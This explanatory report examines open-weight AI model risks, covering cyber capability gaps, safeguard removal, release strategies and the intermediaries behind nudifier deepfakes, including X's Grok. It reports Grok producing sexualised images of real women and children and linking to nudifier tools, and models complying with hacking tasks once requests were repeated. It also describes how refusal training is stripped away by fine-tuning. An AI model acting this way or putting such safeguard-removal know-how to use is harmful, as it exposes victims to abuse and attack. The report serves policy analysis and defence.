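The first premise is true, but having a copy of a large model is not the same as being able to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service in mid-July 2026. Three days later, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports. Most people who want to use a model that large will have to go through some company's servers, and that company can turn them away. This protection is temporary, though. A 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best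 models' performance within a year or less. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

The second premise is also well supported. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans all require control over access, so they cannot protect a copy on someone else's computer. Refusal training remains in the weights when they are copied, but it is often easy to reverse. An attacker can collect examples of harmful requests with helpful answers and fine-tune the model on them until it stops refusing. The underlying skills remain because refusal training suppresses them without erasing them. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove refusals quickly and easily. Özcan and colleagues describe a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, a change that standard tests often fail to detect.

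Recent open-weight models have had few safeguards for attackers to remove. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or break into simulated networks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Open-weight safeguards are therefore weak partly for technical reasons and partly because some developers have put little effort into them.

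A developer cannot undo the decision to publish model weights, but others can still act to limit harm afterwards. Cloud companies can refuse customers, sites that host modified models can remove them, and software makers can fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

A decision not to publish model weights binds only the developer that makes it. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its new Opus 4 model might pose a high risk of helping people make biological and other weapons, and it kept the weights private. The same month, DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, according to Özcan and colleagues. These benchmarks do not measure how useful a model is for making weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. Still, Anthropic's caution did not affect what DeepSeek released.

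Withholding model weights can only delay public access to a capability unless every capable developer does it. Suppose four developers reach the same level of ability in January, March, April and December, and each would normally publish immediately. If the first holds back, the public gets an equivalent model in March, two months later. If the first three hold back, the delay is 11 months. A developer's decision therefore matters most when its closest open competitor is far behind.

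Publication is an unusual choke point. Few organisations can train a leading model, so few are in a position to publish one. But only one of them has to publish for everyone to have access, and persuading that developer to behave better next time does not undo the release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI used two kinds of test to match each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases to estimate the gap.

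The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. Some needed only a general technical background, while the hardest required at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

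AISI built simulated company networks that a model had to attack on its own. One, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model.

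The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have narrowed. In April 2026, however, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat these jumps.

Other estimates, from Epoch AI, CAISI and the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?*, cover different models or a wider range of abilities. The post compares results on 17 benchmarks.

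| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability of the best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
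| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The October figure is slightly longer than AISI's range suggests for the best open model, but the tests differ, so it isn't good evidence that the gap has grown. The last two rows may be more informative. Developers can prepare their models, deliberately or not, for a public benchmark but not for questions they have never seen. If that explains the difference, the longer estimates are closer to the truth.

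The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also reports that GLM-5.3 did worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on one such test, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks on another, against 247.

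The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern when it tested Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the best closed models lead by more in staying reliable over a long operation than in basic security knowledge. On one test of such operations, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

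### What a release adds

Even a very capable open model may not make the world much more dangerous if attackers already have something as good. The relevant measure is its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Estimating marginal risk requires a baseline, and choosing a different one can change the conclusion.

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because AISI and CAISI tested it just before Moonshot published the weights. It was moderately better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking until then. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. On a test of developing attacks on the software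 inside Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

Kimi K3 added no capability beyond that of the best closed models. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and could run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 of the 41 browser tasks, while Kimi K3 never could. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on for ordinary customers. Whether closed models belong in the baseline therefore depends on how many attackers can get past those safeguards. Kimi K3 offers little to attackers who can, but it gives the rest a tool that no one monitors.

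Developers who compare each release only with the one before it can miss a large cumulative increase in harm. Suppose that each new open model increases the expected harm from hacking by 10%, and that developers consider 10% acceptable. After eight releases, the expected harm has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although no one approved an increase of more than 10%. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2025, would show the total, but the eighth developer would then also be blamed for harm that the other seven had already made possible.

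A release can also add risk by making an existing ability cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run of its network attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model gets less far in each run, but this matters little to a criminal who can try hundreds of companies and needs only one with weak defences.

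Marginal risk also varies between harms. Anyone has been able to download an image generator since 2022, so another one adds little to the problem of sexual deepfakes unless it is much easier to use or makes much better images. By contrast, Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 suggest that publishing a model with the same knowledge of biology would add a great deal to the risk of biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, but that alone doesn't show that GLM-5.2 knows anything dangerous. AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

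### What attackers use now

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software, originally written for security testing, that directs an AI model through an attack. The NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

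An illegal reseller sells access to a hosted model, usually through accounts that don't belong to its customers. So attackers have at least two cheap ways to get a model, and only one depends on published weights. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) adds that underground markets sell jailbroken models and complete AI hacking services. If every open-weight model disappeared, many attackers would presumably turn to the resellers. That would still help defenders, because the developer of a hosted model has some chance of noticing the traffic and closing the accounts. The NCSC gives no figures for how many attackers use each method, so it is hard to say how much this would help.

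According to the NCSC, the attackers have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The AI mainly makes them faster, cheaper and more persistent. But this may change. In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 some security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had made public but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack browsers that did not have them. It produced attacks for six Firefox releases, each costing roughly $1,000 and needing only one click from the victim.

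### What people gain from open weights

Privacy is the simplest benefit of publishing weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computers sends no data to its developer, which is why Hugging Face could analyze stolen credentials with GLM-5.2. A hospital could work with patient records in the same way.

Open-weight models are also dependable, since nobody can change or withdraw them. When Anthropic suspended the hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a business that had built its product on an open-weight model would have been unaffected. The same irreversibility makes open weights dangerous, so developers can't offer the benefit without the risk.

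The lower price of open models helps legitimate users as well as criminals. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. That difference can determine whether a university or small company in a poor country can afford a project. Özcan and colleagues report that the number of people from Africa, Asia and Latin America contributing to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose sharply in 2024. GitHub attributed this indirectly to open AI tools. There is little evidence on the wider economic benefit, and most of it comes from studies of open-source software, which may not apply to open models.

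Independent researchers need model weights for some of their work. They have to examine and change the weights to study how a model represents a falsehood internally, or whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for part of its research.

Open release also limits the power of the few companies that make the best closed models. Mistral, for example, presents open weights as a way for France to depend less on foreign technology. But the most capable open models now come mainly from a few Chinese companies, which publish them for their own reasons. Publishing Kimi K3 let other companies run it on their own computers when Moonshot had run out of capacity. A Z.ai director said that openness was necessary "right now" to get people to use its models, which suggests that it may not always be necessary.

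People disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 helped to identify in 269 open-source projects. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture also expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. That seems the safer assumption for now, at least for organisations with small security teams.

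### Making a model safer before release

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, for example by removing papers on making viruses more transmissible. Fine-tuning can switch off a model's refusals, but if the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. In experiments, filtering has withstood fine-tuning much better than refusal training has. However, a user can still paste a missing document into a request, and the model may understand it well enough to help.

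Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because dangerous biological knowledge forms a fairly small and distinct part of the data. Hacking skills overlap with those of any good programmer. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's security abilities emerged during post-training, the later stage when a developer improves a model's behaviour and skills. If so, removing hacking manuals from the original data would not have prevented those abilities.

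Other methods are meant to make a finished model resistant to modification. In one approach, called tampering attack resistance, the developer trains the model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards, so that real attempts take more work. Another encrypts the weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model. Machine unlearning is meant to erase selected knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues consider all three promising but immature. It is unclear, for example, whether unlearning erases knowledge or only hides it until someone retrains the model. Even partial protection would be useful if modifying the model took a month instead of an afternoon, but one skilled person who succeeded could share the modified model with everyone else.

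The developer can also attack its own model before publishing it. It removes the refusals from a copy, fine-tunes that copy on harmful tasks and measures how dangerous it has become. This measures the risk of publication better than testing the model as released, because attackers won't leave the safeguards in place. OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since 2019 over safety concerns. Before publishing the model in August 2025, it trained altered copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even these fell short of its threshold for high risk.

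Such a test shows only what the developer's own team managed to do with the methods of the time. Attackers may later find better training data or connect the model to better software for directing attacks. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and respond to the new result, but once the weights are public, a new result can serve only as a warning.

### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should release each model only as openly as they have shown to be safe, rather than choose between open and closed. Most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the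 weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

Government institutes such as AISI would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields like biosecurity. No common standard exists yet. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal testing.

The middle tier is the hardest to maintain, because every approved researcher receives a copy that could leak. Suppose each institution has a 0.5% chance per year of losing the weights through theft or carelessness. With 20 institutions, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰). With 500, it is about 92%. Meta restricted distribution of its first LLaMA model in 2023, and someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it gives researchers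 less freedom and costs the developer money to run.

Z.ai used a simpler form of tiered release for GLM-5.3. In August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, so the restricted stage lasted about two months at most. It gave the partners time to find and fix some flaws before attackers had the model, but it did not make the model safer to publish.

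### Kimi K3 and the threat of restrictions

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July, which left eleven days in which it could still have decided not to. K3 ranked third among all models, open or closed, on one widely used index.

During that time, American officials threatened to act against the company. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had used NVIDIA chips in violation of export controls. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed.

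Distillation probably does not explain most of K3's ability. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it did not, although his employer would benefit if the public believed it did. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate its effect. American developers have a commercial interest in restrictions whether or not the accusation is true. Uren cites an Axios source who said the leading companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

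AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The timing shows that governments can test a model after it launches as a hosted service and before its weights are published. But neither institute had the power to delay the release, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company released the weights on 27 July as planned.

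The debate then turned to whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, links Washington's concern to the models' growing use outside China. A commentary, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), urges the government to listen to the American technology industry. It warns that if the models were banned, developers in other countries would keep using them, American researchers would fall behind, and talks with Beijing on AI safety would suffer. Uren also opposes an outright ban, because the Chinese models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in security work.

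These objections are strong if the aim is to prevent misuse. A ban would mostly affect people who obey the law, and a hacker who already has the weights would ignore it. Sanctions on Moonshot could make its next model harder to build or sell, but they would not remove existing copies of K3. A ban makes more sense if the aim is to protect American companies from a cheaper competitor, but officials should argue openly for that different justification.

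The Chinese government is in a better position to act than the US government because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and it could stop them before they publish. In July, it was reportedly considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. Until then, it had promoted AI as a public good for all humanity. Uren suspects it will not tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards for long, and he expected the frequent releases to end soon. They continued at least into the autumn, when GLM-5.3 became available. If China imposes limits, the best new open models will come from developers in other countries, and the gap between open and closed models may widen.

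The United States has focused its pre-release oversight on closed models. Under the White House's voluntary framework, introduced by August 2026, the government reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but the framework reportedly does not cover open ones. The government is therefore not checking open models, even though their developers, unlike those of closed models, can't correct a mistake after release.

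### Controls that still work after publication

American export law has generally not restricted published information. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, partly because no licensing office can supervise a file that anyone can download. A developer therefore needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. The government never enforced the control on weights and dropped it in November 2026.

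In June 2026, the Commerce Department also applied export law to hosted models in its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could do this because Anthropic controlled every request to the models. The same order would have been pointless for Kimi K3 after 27 July.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right choke points. Computing power is the most obvious one, because a copy of a large model is useless without the chips to run it. The November rule on remote access to chips fits this reasoning, since it could make it harder for a Chinese company to rent enough computing power to train the next Kimi or to run a very large number of copies of the current one.

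The rule would do much less against a small group of attackers. A criminal who needs only one copy of a model can stay far below the rule's threshold, or pay a legitimate hosting company for access without revealing the purpose. The hosting company then has the best chance of noticing the misuse, as the developer would have if it had kept the weights.

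## Hosting sites, app stores, search engines and payment companies

A company that rents a server to an anonymous customer is one of several intermediaries between an AI model and the people harmed with it. The best evidence on what intermediaries can do comes from sexual deepfakes, where journalists and researchers have spent years tracing the companies that support "nudifiers", services that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude image.

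The map by Ding and colleagues sorts 11 technologies into five roles:

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creating images | Training datasets; AI models; apps and websites that give access to the models |
| Distributing images | Social networks, messaging services and dedicated deepfake sites |
| Helping people find tools and images | Deepfake forums; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
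| Providing infrastructure | Sites where developers share code and models; hosting, domain name and sign-in services |
| Collecting money | Payment companies |

Ding and colleagues built the map from more than a hundred sources, including academic studies, investigative journalism, company policies and laws. They grouped technologies by what each contributes to the abuse, and looked for more sources when they noticed gaps. They focused on technologies that several concrete sources documented. This method can show that a technology contributes to the abuse, but not how much the abuse would change without it.

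### Hosting and sign-in services

Nudifier sites rely heavily on a few large technology companies. Santiago Lakatos, an investigative researcher, reviewed 85 such sites for the publication Indicator. Their source code suggested that Amazon and Cloudflare hosted or delivered the pages of 62, and visitors to 53 could sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study with funding from AISI, covers 181 sites, of which 104 used Cloudflare to speed up their pages and protect them from attack. The institute does not suggest that the infrastructure companies knew what they were supporting.

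Cloudflare has a big share of the market but is replaceable, like the largest domain registrar in the spam study. The institute expects nudifiers to move quickly to other providers unless several providers act together. If Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites and nine in ten found a replacement, only about 10 of the 181 sites would close.

Providers could do better by pursuing operators instead of single sites. When the institute examined 28 sites closely, it found at least 12 groups of web domains that each appeared to have a common owner. An operator that loses one domain can send customers to another, but would have more trouble if a provider closed all of its accounts at once.

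Losing Google sign-in would be a smaller inconvenience, since a site can let people register by email. In late 2025, six of the ten leading nudifiers that Indicator tracks still offered Google sign-in. Those ten sites had more than 10 million visits that October, 4% more than six months earlier.

MrDeepFakes, a deepfake site with more than 650,000 users, shut down in early May 2025. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost too much data to continue. The lost data may have mattered as much as the lost provider, because a site with a backup can reopen elsewhere. Many of its users had already moved once, from a Reddit forum with about 90,000 subscribers that Reddit banned in February 2018.

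### Sites that share models

People who make deepfakes on their own computers often start with an open-weight image model and add a small file that teaches it a particular person's appearance. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model contains a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, W. Full fine-tuning could change all one million of them. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two narrow grids, B (1,000 × 8) and A (8 × 1,000), so that the layer uses

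W + BA.

B and A together contain 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as W, so the file is cheap to make, quick to copy and easy to upload elsewhere.

Researchers have counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants of image models, most of them sexual. Many were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, until it banned models of real people in April 2025. The news site 404 Media then found that users had saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to Ding and colleagues.

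A ban on one site therefore has little effect on what determined users can get. It may still have discouraged casual users, since the 5,000 figure counts files and does not measure how many people followed them. If the large hosting sites all removed the same files and blocked new copies, the remaining sources would be harder to find.

### App stores

Most people install phone apps through Apple's or Google's store, so this stage is much more concentrated than web hosting. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. Its report, *Broken Promises*, identifies 64 apps that could undress the women or put them in minimal clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. Both companies already had rules against such apps.

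The apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million. The stores take up to 30% of purchases. The totals overstate the demand for nudification, because many of the apps have ordinary uses such as making avatars or trying on clothes. But they suggest that the stores had a financial reason to ignore nudification.

After sharing its list, the group counted 27 apps that Apple had removed and 31 that Google had removed, leaving 20 and 24 in place. A second investigation in April found that both stores still offered nudifiers and ran advertisements for similar apps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found many nudifiers in March, but the same searches returned none in June.

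So the two companies could largely clear their search results of openly advertised nudifiers, although it took about five months and repeated publicity. General photo editors and face-swapping apps are harder to police because a keyword search won't reveal that people can misuse them. Users can also turn to websites or the many nudifier bots on the messaging service Telegram.

### Search engines and advertising

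The institute used estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb to see how people reached the ten most popular nudifier sites between December 2025 and February 2026:

| Route | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
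| Display advertising | 4.4 | 2.7% |

If search engines hid these sites completely and people who now arrive through search found no other way to reach them, the sites would immediately lose about a quarter of their visits. The eventual loss could be larger, because some people who now go directly to a site may have first found it through search.

A simple search on Google, Bing or Yahoo produced links to nudifiers on the first page. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the three companies to show warnings and steer users away from such tools. The institute found that six AI chatbots, including Grok, refused to list nudifiers when asked, so companies can recognise at least the most obvious requests. But Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* documents cases in which Grok recommended and linked to nudifiers in replies on X.

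Promoters also try to evade automated checks. Patane found that they had planted documents advertising nudifiers on university and government websites, which search engines tend to treat as reliable. Some advertised pages contained code meant to hide the real site from automated systems while sending human visitors to it. On Facebook, promoters avoided words like "undress" in their advertisements and promised "spicy" videos instead.

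Meta has banned the promotion of nudifiers, yet Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for them on its platforms in 2025. Meta earns money from advertisements and can inspect each one before it runs, so it has less excuse than a search engine that must rank the whole web. Better screening would probably have a modest effect on established sites, because display advertising brought 2.7% of visits, but it might do more to stop new sites from finding customers.

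### Payment companies

Banks were the bottleneck in the spam business, and the attorneys general hoped payment companies would be one for deepfakes. Also in 2025, they asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to stop serving sellers of nudification tools.

Nudifiers depend less on card payments than spam shops did. Most give new users between one and five free images, and some then charge as little as $1 per image. A teenager who wants a single picture may therefore never pay. Payment companies that refuse to serve nudifiers hurt the business but don't block every image.

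The sellers have also found ways around the card companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue closely examined 28 sites, and several offered card payments that passed through a cryptocurrency company, which makes it harder for banks to tell what the customer is buying. One site recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. That gives Apple and Google another chance to intervene, though people also spend Stars on harmless things.

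These arrangements suggest that nudifiers find it difficult or risky to rely on ordinary card accounts, but they don't show how many customers gave up when paying became less convenient. Many customers of the booter services gave up, but those services had no free version. Measuring the effect on nudifiers would require comparing their sales and use before and after a payment company withdrew.

### Grok and the pressure on X

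Grok is different because it is too famous to reappear quietly under another name. Elon Musk's companies controlled the model, the chatbot and X, the social network that displayed the images.

In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and girls by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same public threads. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

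Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews. On the day of the deadline, X limited image generation through the Grok chatbot on its network to paying subscribers. But Ding and colleagues explain that people without a subscription could still use the same model through the Grok website, the Grok app and other parts of X. xAI hosted the model, so it could have applied one filter to all of these services.

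Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X introduced safeguards against edits that undress people. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether.

Meanwhile, Apple was privately pressuring both companies. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter to three US senators, which NBC News obtained and reported in April. Apple had found that an updated version of the X app "substantially resolved its violations" (quoted in MacTech, 2026), but it rejected the first revised version of the Grok app and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. It accepted a later version.

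The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 428,000 posts between November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Some of the December images were still on X in late March.

Reuters, however, found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Reuters and the institute may have tested different versions of Grok or accessed it in different ways.

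Regulators have been much slower than Apple. On 14 October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. By then, X had fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission is also investigating X. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the result will show whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

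The effect of Apple's threat can't be separated from that of the regulators, the press and the campaigners, who all acted within a few weeks. But Apple had the practical advantage of being able to examine each new version of the app and refuse to distribute it until the developer made changes. The threat was serious for xAI because it had a large legitimate business to protect, while a small nudifier has less to lose.

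### Deepfakes made without a commercial service

Cui and colleagues studied non-commercial deepfakes on 4chan, an anonymous forum where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images.

The team collected 80,366 posts from one board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Software picked out the sexual images, and a commercial detector then picked out those it judged to be AI-generated. A second detector looked for real photographs in which only the clothing had changed. These steps yielded 15,902 images. The team also included all 8,203 videos it could process, because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

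Open models dominated. The detector attributed about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open video model. These attributions are estimates, but they fit the many tutorials and modified models that the board's users exchanged. One version of Stable Diffusion needs only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, while Wan needs 24 gigabytes.

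About 56% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The team's software for recognising celebrities was right 88% of the time in a test on 100 images. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, the true share of ordinary people would be about 58%, so its errors probably do not explain the result. The choice of forum may explain part of the difference, because MrDeepFakes, which earlier researchers studied, allowed only celebrity targets, while 4chan has no such rule. The comparison therefore can't measure how fast the abuse of ordinary people has grown, but focusing on celebrities would still miss many victims.

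Cui and colleagues conclude that the sites that share models, deliver images and host private groups need to act together, because moderation on one platform is not enough. They also call for stronger safeguards in open models, though nobody can add these to copies people already have.

Their data suggest another possible target, the small group of active producers who fulfil requests and teach newcomers. The most prolific of them made 780 of the 24,105 items. Removing a few of these producers could reduce the supply more than blocking many requesters. But the producers are anonymous, so removing them would probably require police work as well as moderation.

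### Which companies the laws cover

Many nudifiers are hard to sue. One of the busiest has registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. By contrast, Apple, Google and Cloudflare are large American companies with known addresses. This is a good reason to regulate intermediaries, but most of the laws apply to other parts of the supply chain:

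| Law | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Public platforms | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours |
| California, 2024 | Social media platforms | Give users an accessible way to report images |
| New York, 2024 | Websites | Remove images permanently if a court orders it |
| Tennessee, 2025 | People who possess, make or distribute the tools | Stay away from tools designed to create the prohibited images |
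| Arkansas, 2025 | Providers and developers of image generators | Have reasonable safeguards or risk a lawsuit by the state |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Owners of websites, apps and other services | Do not let users nudify images |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms and search engines | Reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it when it appears |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Providers of nudifiers, and services that carry images | Do not supply nudifiers; remove flagged images within 48 hours |
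| EU ban on nudification tools | Nudification tools | In effect since the week of 3 December 2026 |

The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act has applied since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The duty helps a victim who has found an image on a public platform, but it does nothing about the service that made the image.

Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly target technology companies. Nearly all the others punish people who make, request or share the images. Minnesota passed its law just as the researchers finished this count, and they read it as not covering the underlying models.

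Small differences in wording can decide which companies a law covers. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool is designed to do, while Arkansas's depends on how someone has used it. If someone makes a deepfake with a general photo editor that has weak safeguards, the company offering it could be liable in Arkansas but might not be in Tennessee. A company offering a purpose-built nudifier that nobody has used yet could be liable in Tennessee but might not be in Arkansas.

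The state laws that Ding and colleagues mapped apply to the distribution or creation of images. None singles out app stores, search engines, web hosts or payment companies. Britain goes further by giving search engines legal duties. In the most serious cases, a British court can also order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it.

British law has gaps too. Unlike platforms and search engines, app stores do not have to assess the risk of illegal content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that many AI chatbots fall partly or entirely outside the Online Safety Act. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. The existing duties have not been enough so far, since nudifiers were still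 easy to find through search engines months after those duties took effect.

### Private censorship and lawful adult content

Giving intermediaries more responsibility also gives them more power over lawful speech. Apple's rules prohibit content that is "just plain creepy", which could describe a horror film. If Apple removes an app under such a rule, the developer loses access to iPhone users even if no court has found anything illegal. The public learned how Apple had handled Grok only because its letter to the senators leaked. Few people would object to Apple's purpose in that case, but it could use the same power against an unpopular political app.

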